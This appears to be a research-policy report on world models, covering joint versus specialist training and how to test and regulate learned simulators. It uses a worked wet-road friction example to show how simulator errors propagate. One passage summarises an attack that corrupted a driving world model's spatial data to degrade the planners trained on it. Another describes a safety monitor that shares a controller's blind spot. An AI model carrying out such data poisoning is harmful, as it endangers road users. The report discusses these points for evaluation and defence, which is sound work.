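- In *ACE-Brain-0* (2026), a model trained jointly on spatial reasoning, driving, drones and robot tasks scored 1.3 to 8.6 points below specialists in each area.
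- *UniG2U-Bench* (2026) found that models that both understand and generate images often understand them less well than the vision-language models they came from.

The ACE-Brain-0 developers recovered most of the loss by training specialists separately and then merging them. After more reinforcement learning, the merged model scored within half a point of the driving and drone specialists and ahead of the other two. This suggests that much of the loss came from how the developers trained the joint model rather than from an incompatibility between the tasks.

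Joint training can also outperform separate training. *UniAction* (2026) compares one video model trained on four forms of action with four separate models, one for each form. Each separate model had the same design as the joint model and was trained on the same examples equally often, so the four together had four times as many parameters. The joint model still followed the actions more faithfully, probably because it learned something about how scenes change from each form of data. But all four tasks were versions of predicting video from actions, so they have more in common than drawing a cup and grasping it do.

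Many unified systems keep some parts separate. Cosmos 3 has one set of parameters for reasoning and another for generating images, sound and actions, and the two exchange information at every layer. It also has separate input and output layers for each type of robot or vehicle. Sharing such layers across datasets lowered X-World's success rate from 98.5 to 97.4 per cent, which supports keeping them separate. Whether such a system counts as one network or several connected ones depends partly on definition.

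### Unequal data

Li admits that renderers have abundant internet video, while simulators are short of 3D models and planners are short of robot demonstrations. If a developer mixed V-JEPA 2's million hours of video with its 62 hours of robot recordings and drew examples at random, only about one in 16,000 would come from a robot. If the developer raised the robots' share to 10 per cent, the network would train on each robot recording about 1,800 times for every pass through the video, and might memorise it. The surgical controller mentioned earlier had a similar problem. It performed best at 80,000 training steps and then got worse, which its developers attribute to overfitting on the few demonstrations.

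The Shanghai team sees the imbalance as a reason to unify. In *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models*, it argues that the diversity of its training data limits how well a model handles new situations, and that only the internet offers enough diversity. It therefore proposes starting with web video, filtering it for useful physical interactions, and finishing with a small set of real robot recordings. Results from *Cosmos Policy* suggest that a good video model can work with little robot data. With 50 demonstrations per task, Cosmos Policy succeeded 67.1 per cent of the time on a simulated kitchen test, about as often as an earlier video-based controller did with 300 (66.0 per cent).

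More video can't fill every gap, however, because video doesn't directly record force and seldom shows the same scene twice with different actions.

### Acting in time

A film viewer can wait a minute for a clip, but a robot needs its next movement much sooner. In the experiments by Yuan and colleagues, the version that generated video before acting took 810 milliseconds to respond, while the one that skipped the video took 190. A cup sliding across a table at 20 centimetres per second would move about 16 centimetres during the longer delay and about 4 during the shorter one. The November version of *X-World* (2026) reports a response time of 46 milliseconds on an Nvidia H100, in which the cup would move less than a centimetre.

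Developers are therefore building planners that can run without rendering. *W2A* (2026) describes a method that uses a video model only as a teacher and discards it before the robot starts work. This supports Li's view that the tasks share knowledge, although the final model only plans. *TAPESTRY* (2026) trains one network to generate video, video with actions, or actions alone, so the network doesn't have to produce pixels when the robot needs only actions. This is close to Li's idea of a model that switches outputs.

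### What would count against unification

A unified model that loses to specialists today doesn't refute Li, because she presents unification as an endpoint. The more informative measurement is how the gap changes as models grow:

G(N) = specialist's score − unified model's score

Here N is the amount of data and computing power, which has to be the same for both sides. Suppose the gap is 8 points for small models, 4 for models ten times larger and 2 for models a hundred times larger. The conflict between the tasks would then seem to come from limited capacity, which would support Li's prediction. If the gap were 8, 7 and 7 points instead, the tasks would seem to conflict for a more basic reason.

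*Probing the Impact of Scale on Data-Efficient, Generalist Transformer World Models* (2026) provides the sort of evidence that would help. It compares one network trained to predict 26 Atari games with networks trained on one game each. At the same size, the shared network predicted individual games less accurately. But the single-game networks began to overfit as they grew, while enlarging the shared network never made it worse. This favours unification at large scale, though different games are a poor substitute for different kinds of output, and the experiment measured prediction error, not success at playing.

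Nobody can yet compare a shared model with specialists on all three of Li's outputs, because Atlas doesn't output robot movements and Cosmos 3 doesn't output an explicit state. Cosmos 3 is competitive with specialists on the outputs it does produce. Its larger model scored 80.0 on a text-to-video test, against 79.1 for Veo 3.1. But NVIDIA also released separately tuned versions for making images from text, animating images and controlling a robot. If developers still need such versions when the shared model is much larger and trained on far more robot data, that would be evidence against one network being best at everything.

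A fair test would also have to score the geometry and physical properties that a simulator outputs. The experiments so far mostly connect video with actions, so they provide little evidence on whether a network that draws and grasps a cup well could also output the cup's mass.

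## Testing and regulating world models by function

Li's division is also useful outside research for deciding what evidence a developer should produce before anyone relies on a world model. Zhang and colleagues, including Li, argue in their July 2026 Stanford brief that tests should match what a system does. People can judge a renderer for concept art by how convincing its pictures look. A simulator for infrastructure planning needs correct geometry and physics, and a robot's planner needs repeated trials in varied real conditions.

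Evidence takes more work to gather for simulators than for renderers, and more still for planners. An art director can judge a renderer's picture in seconds, an engineer has to compare a simulator's numbers with measurements, and someone testing a planner on a robot has to reset the scene after every trial. For interactive systems, Zhang and colleagues also ask whether skills transfer. A surgeon who rehearses on a simulated patient should operate better on a real one, not just score better in the simulation.

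### Kind and use

In the same brief, Zhang and colleagues warn that capability thresholds for renderers, simulators and planners are "easily gamed or outgrown", and conclude that safeguards should depend on where and how people use a system.

Suppose a law required physical testing only for simulators. A developer could avoid the test by removing the geometry from a product and selling the video alone, since the product would then count as a renderer. If the same robotics company used the video for the same training, its robot would still learn from the same mistaken physics. A system's category can also change, as Cosmos 3's does with its settings. Regulators would test Marble lightly or strictly depending on whether they classed it as a renderer or a simulator.

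The two positions conflict less than they first seem to. In the interview with Stanford HAI, Li argues that a system's requirements depend on what it does, which suggests rules for each kind. But the brief's examples all name a use as well as a kind, and the required test changes with the use. The table adds some invented cases to these examples.

| Kind | Little at stake | Much at stake |
|---|---|---|
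| Renderer | Concept art: viewers judge the look | Training videos for a robot: objects must move as real ones do |
| Simulator | A game level: players must not fall through the floor | A flood plan: water levels must match measurements |
| Planner | A game character: players judge its behaviour | A robot among people: repeated trials in varied real conditions |

The positions are compatible if a model's kind suggests what to measure, while its use determines how accurate the result must be and who should check it. Even then, the kind is only a first guide. A renderer produces pictures, but if it is used to train robots, testers should measure motion. The division is therefore less useful for policy than Li implies in her interview, because a regulator could write most of the necessary rules knowing only a model's use, but very few knowing only its kind.

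Rules based on use also have a weakness, because the company that trains a general-purpose model may not know what its customers will do with it. Zhang and colleagues discuss this as a problem of liability. After an accident, a court might have to ask whether the deployer used the system outside the setting it was tested in, whether the operator had enough information to override it, and whether the hardware maker chose sensors the model couldn't handle.

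### A convincing simulator with the wrong friction

Policymakers have mostly focused on the content language models generate and on limiting which actions AI agents may take. Zhang and colleagues argue that world models also require checking whether the learned environment is valid. They call an error in it "a counterfeit of physical reality". An environment with such an error can look flawless, and every system that trains in it inherits the error.

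Their main example is a self-driving car that learns to drive in a simulator that understates the risk of skidding in rain. The developer then tests the car in the same simulator. They give no figures, but a short calculation shows how large the effect can be. Friction can slow a car by at most μg, where μ is the coefficient of friction and g is 9.8 metres per second squared. Ignoring reaction time, a car travelling at speed v therefore needs a braking distance of

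d = v² / 2μg

Suppose the simulator uses a friction coefficient of 0.7 for a wet road where the true value is 0.4, and the car can detect objects up to 40 metres ahead.

1. During training, the car gets a reward for arriving quickly without hitting anything. The highest speed from which it can stop within 40 metres in the simulator is √(2 × 0.7 × 9.8 × 40), or 23.4 metres per second (84 km/h), so it learns to drive at about that speed.
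2. During testing, an examiner places obstacles 40 metres ahead in the same simulator. The car stops in time, whether the examiner runs ten tests or a million.
3. On the real road, the car needs 70 metres to stop. It reaches the obstacle at 15.3 metres per second (55 km/h). The highest safe speed would have been 17.7 metres per second (64 km/h).

A million successful runs establish only that the car can stop on a road with a friction coefficient of 0.7. More runs reduce the statistical uncertainty but don't correct the mistaken coefficient.

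Training with varied friction helps only if the range includes the real road's friction. A car that trained with frictions from 0.6 to 0.8, and chose its speed for the lowest, would drive at 21.7 metres per second and still need 60 metres to stop on the real road.

A second simulator could reveal the problem even if it were also wrong. With a friction coefficient of 0.5, it would give a braking distance of 56 metres, and the car would fail the test. But the two simulators must have different errors, and simulators from two developers who both used dry-weather footage might share the same one. In a similar example from Stanford Law School's *World Foundation Models and the Oversight of Physical AI*, a warehouse robot's controller and its safety monitor both rely on one camera. If a pallet blocks the view, the monitor may approve the controller's mistake.

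A braking test on a wet track would reveal the simulator's error without a dangerous emergency stop at full speed. The simulator predicts that the car will stop from 10 metres per second in 7.3 metres, but it would actually take 12.8. Solving the formula for μ gives the true value of 0.4, and the developer can then correct the simulator and retrain the car. However, the testers have to think of measuring friction in the rain. Zhang and colleagues expect even good tests to miss some rare conditions, so they also want monitoring and incident reports after deployment.

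### Classifying by guarantee

The car would also have been safe with a less precise simulator that output a range to show its uncertainty. Suppose the simulator gave the friction of the wet road as between 0.35 and 0.75. A planner that allowed for the lowest value would drive at no more than 16.6 metres per second, and the car would stop in 35 metres on the real road.

Li's three kinds don't distinguish this simulator from the overconfident one, since both output the state of the road. This is the practical force of the objection in *Reduced-Order Models* that none of her categories covers whether a model knows when it is wrong. The paper's own definition, for systems such as power grids and chemical plants where a single bad action can be disastrous, requires four properties:

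- The predictions respect physical laws such as the conservation of energy and mass.
- The model puts a limit on its error, or at least flags an unreliable prediction, before a controller acts on it.
- It computes fast enough for the system it helps to control.
- It predicts what an intervention would cause, not merely how events usually continue.

The definition implies an acceptance test. For every action the model proposes, it must either predict the result within a certified tolerance or decline to predict.

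This test can reverse a ranking based on accuracy. Suppose model A is right in 95 situations out of 100 and gives no warning in the other 5, while model B is right in 80 and declines to predict in the other 20. Only B passes, although A is right more often. The operator of a chemical plant can take over in B's 20 cases, but nobody knows in advance which 5 of A's predictions are wrong. A model that always declined would also pass, so the paper adds that refusals should be informative.

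The main evidence that such a model is possible comes from a data centre in the early 2010s. Engineers compressed about 100 temperature readings into ten or fewer numbers and predicted how these would respond to changes in the air conditioning. Before each prediction, the program calculated a limit on the error based on how far the new conditions were from those in the training data. The uncertainty was a few per cent within the range of the training data and about ten per cent outside it, with larger errors in places. The engineers also set a time limit of some tens of seconds, beyond which the predictions should not be trusted. The system used tens of per cent less energy for cooling than the cautious fixed settings it replaced.

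The method worked in only one building, and the engineers would have had to recalibrate it for any other. It also relied on the temperatures following a few simple patterns, which would not be true of a kitchen full of movable objects. *Reduced-Order Models* acknowledges these limits and adds that there is no accepted way to give a neural network's predictions the same kind of guarantee.

Conformal prediction, which derives an error range from a model's past errors, comes closest. Its guarantee holds only if new cases resemble the earlier ones. If the car's developer calibrated it on the simulator's runs, the error range around 0.7 would be narrow and give a false sense of safety. Classifying models by guarantee therefore depends on real measurements as much as Stanford's tests by function do.

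*Reduced-Order Models* adds a requirement that regulators could combine with Li's categories. They could require a simulator used for flood planning to give an error range, and a robot's planner to respond safely in unfamiliar conditions. The paper also proposes having a large learned model suggest actions and a small, verifiable one approve or veto them. This seems practical where engineers already have a compact model of the system, as in the data centre.

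### Benchmarks and proposals

Zhang and colleagues conclude that no existing benchmark is an adequate basis for approving a world model for safety-critical use. Even on the newer benchmarks, which test physical common sense or usefulness to robots, a model can score high despite poor physical reasoning.

The brief therefore recommends that existing safety regimes continue to require rigorous field tests while researchers develop better methods. Its authors consider a rigid set of rules premature. They propose four early safeguards:

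- The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US agency for measurement, should develop shared evaluation methods, and the agencies responsible for each sector should define the relevant operating conditions.
- Independent evaluators should conduct the tests and also choose the test conditions.
- Developers should delete raw sensor data that they no longer need once they have validated a simulator, since recordings of homes and workplaces can reveal people's routines, health and relationships.
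- Systems should keep a time-stamped record of what they perceived, what state they inferred and what they did.

In the wet-road case, such a record would show whether the car failed to detect the water or detected it but used the wrong friction value. Investigators could then tell whether to look for the fault in the sensors or in the simulator.

The call for independent test conditions addresses a problem in public purchasing. A city that buys a driverless shuttle needs to know how the shuttle handles rare and dangerous situations, and simulation is often the only practical way to test them. But the most useful simulator often belongs to the vendor, because it depends on private details of the shuttle's sensors, design and known failures. The city may therefore be unable to tell a robust shuttle from one that does well only in situations the vendor selected. Zhang and colleagues want governments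 to use their power as large customers to obtain access to the vendor's simulator, as well as independent and real-world tests.

They also propose public collections of robot movements and simulation environments, through programmes such as the National AI Research Resource, which gives American researchers access to computing and data. This would help universities and small companies that cannot afford to run fleets of robots.

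According to a disclosure in the brief, Stanford HAI has received money from Nvidia and Google, and Li was running World Labs at the time. Public spending on simulation and a delay in binding rules would suit such companies, but outside inspection of their simulators would not, so the proposals don't simply follow the industry's interests.

### Sorting by how a model learns

In *National Security and Policy Implications of World Models*, published by the American think tank Institute for Security and Technology, Tran (2026) instead separates generative models, which learn by predicting images, from non-generative ones such as the JEPA family.

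Tran's division between generative and JEPA models shows a regulator what evidence will exist after a failure. A generative model leaves a video that investigators can watch, although it may look right even when the physics is wrong. A JEPA model leaves a list of numbers that nobody can read and the behaviour of the robot that used them. Li's division misses this difference because a planner may be either kind of model. But Tran's division doesn't indicate what to test, because it classes both Genie 3, which outputs pictures, and Cosmos Policy, which can move a robot's arms, as generative.

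Tran nevertheless identifies the same central risk as the Stanford brief. The US Defense Department's manual for testing AI-enabled systems requires trials under adversarial conditions, but according to Tran, it doesn't address whether the simulated world a system trained in was trustworthy.

An attacker could also corrupt that world deliberately. Tran describes an experiment in which researchers altered the spatial data given to a driving world model, so that vehicles appeared or vanished and lanes shifted. Evaluators judged the attack successful in up to 55 per cent of the generated videos, which still looked normal. Driving systems trained on the corrupted videos planned about 20 per cent worse. A visual check of the videos would not have protected these systems, but comparing the videos with independent measurements of the same roads might have.

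Because some faults may show only after deployment, Tran suggests that regulators may have to rely more on monitoring, recalls, liability and systems that can intervene during operation. Zhang and colleagues also want monitoring, but only after real-world validation. Validating first is better for errors that testers can foresee, such as misjudged wet-road friction, since a recall might come only after a crash. Tran's measures may be the only protection against errors that nobody foresees.

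### Rules and standards by late 2026

No US agency appears to have responded publicly to the Stanford brief by early December 2026. NIST shares the brief's general complaint, writing that many AI evaluations "do not precisely articulate what has been measured". It also has a project to develop test methods for AI-controlled robots in manufacturing. But on 24 November it opened draft guidance for comment on a different subject. *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) concerns how much AI improves what people can do, not whether a simulated world is accurate.

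Before the brief appeared, vehicle regulators had already gone further by accepting that someone must check the simulator as well as the vehicle. On 24 June, a UN forum adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that manufacturers must show their virtual testing tools meet strict credibility criteria, and must combine simulation with track tests and trials on real roads. European law has included principles for judging the credibility of such tools since the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022).

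The UN rules apply to driving on public roads, regardless of the kind of model involved. According to Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's account of the draft, the rules set no numerical performance thresholds and prescribe no technology, so a learned simulator would presumably have to meet the same criteria as a conventional one. Manufacturers have to present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the vehicle poses no unreasonable risk. They also have to specify the conditions in which it will operate, including the weather, and authorities can demand further tests.

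UNECE's *ADS* (2026), a proposed amendment dated 10 June, would also require manufacturers to document each simulation tool's scope and limitations. In the wet-road case, the manufacturer would have to state whether the car drives in rain and whether anyone had checked the simulator for wet roads. This is a weaker form of the guarantee in *Reduced-Order Models*, because a document written before deployment can list only limitations somebody has noticed and gives no warning when the car enters unfamiliar conditions.

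The rules don't automatically become law in the United States, which would have to adopt them through its own procedures. China is drafting more detailed mandatory standards based on the UN text, according to Xinhua's *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (2026).

The most extensive new evaluation scheme, also Chinese, is REAL, which the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) introduced on 24 November. It has 158 indicators, and its tests range from purely digital ones to ones in real workplaces. According to 智东西's *智源推出物理AI全维度评测体系，四大榜单公布* (2026), the first results are separate rankings for world models, for models that reason about physical situations, and for robot control in simulation and on real machines.

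The world-model ranking covers 16 video generators and 1,113 test items. The best model, Kling 4.0, scored 53.32. Proprietary models averaged 48.7 and open models 30.3. BAAI found persistent weaknesses in spatial reasoning, physical laws, and cause and effect.

In Li's terms, BAAI tests renderers and planners separately but has no ranking for models that output a readable state. The gap is surprising because the academy's director, Wang Zhongyuan, had complained in June that existing evaluations focused too much on video generation, according to 北京商报's *物理AI有了新考场* (2026).

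BAAI's proposed safety standard for robots, by contrast, is based on use. Earlier tests mostly checked whether a robot avoided collisions, kept to its path and held objects securely. A robot can do all of that and still hurt someone, so the new standard would assess whether its behaviour actually harms people.
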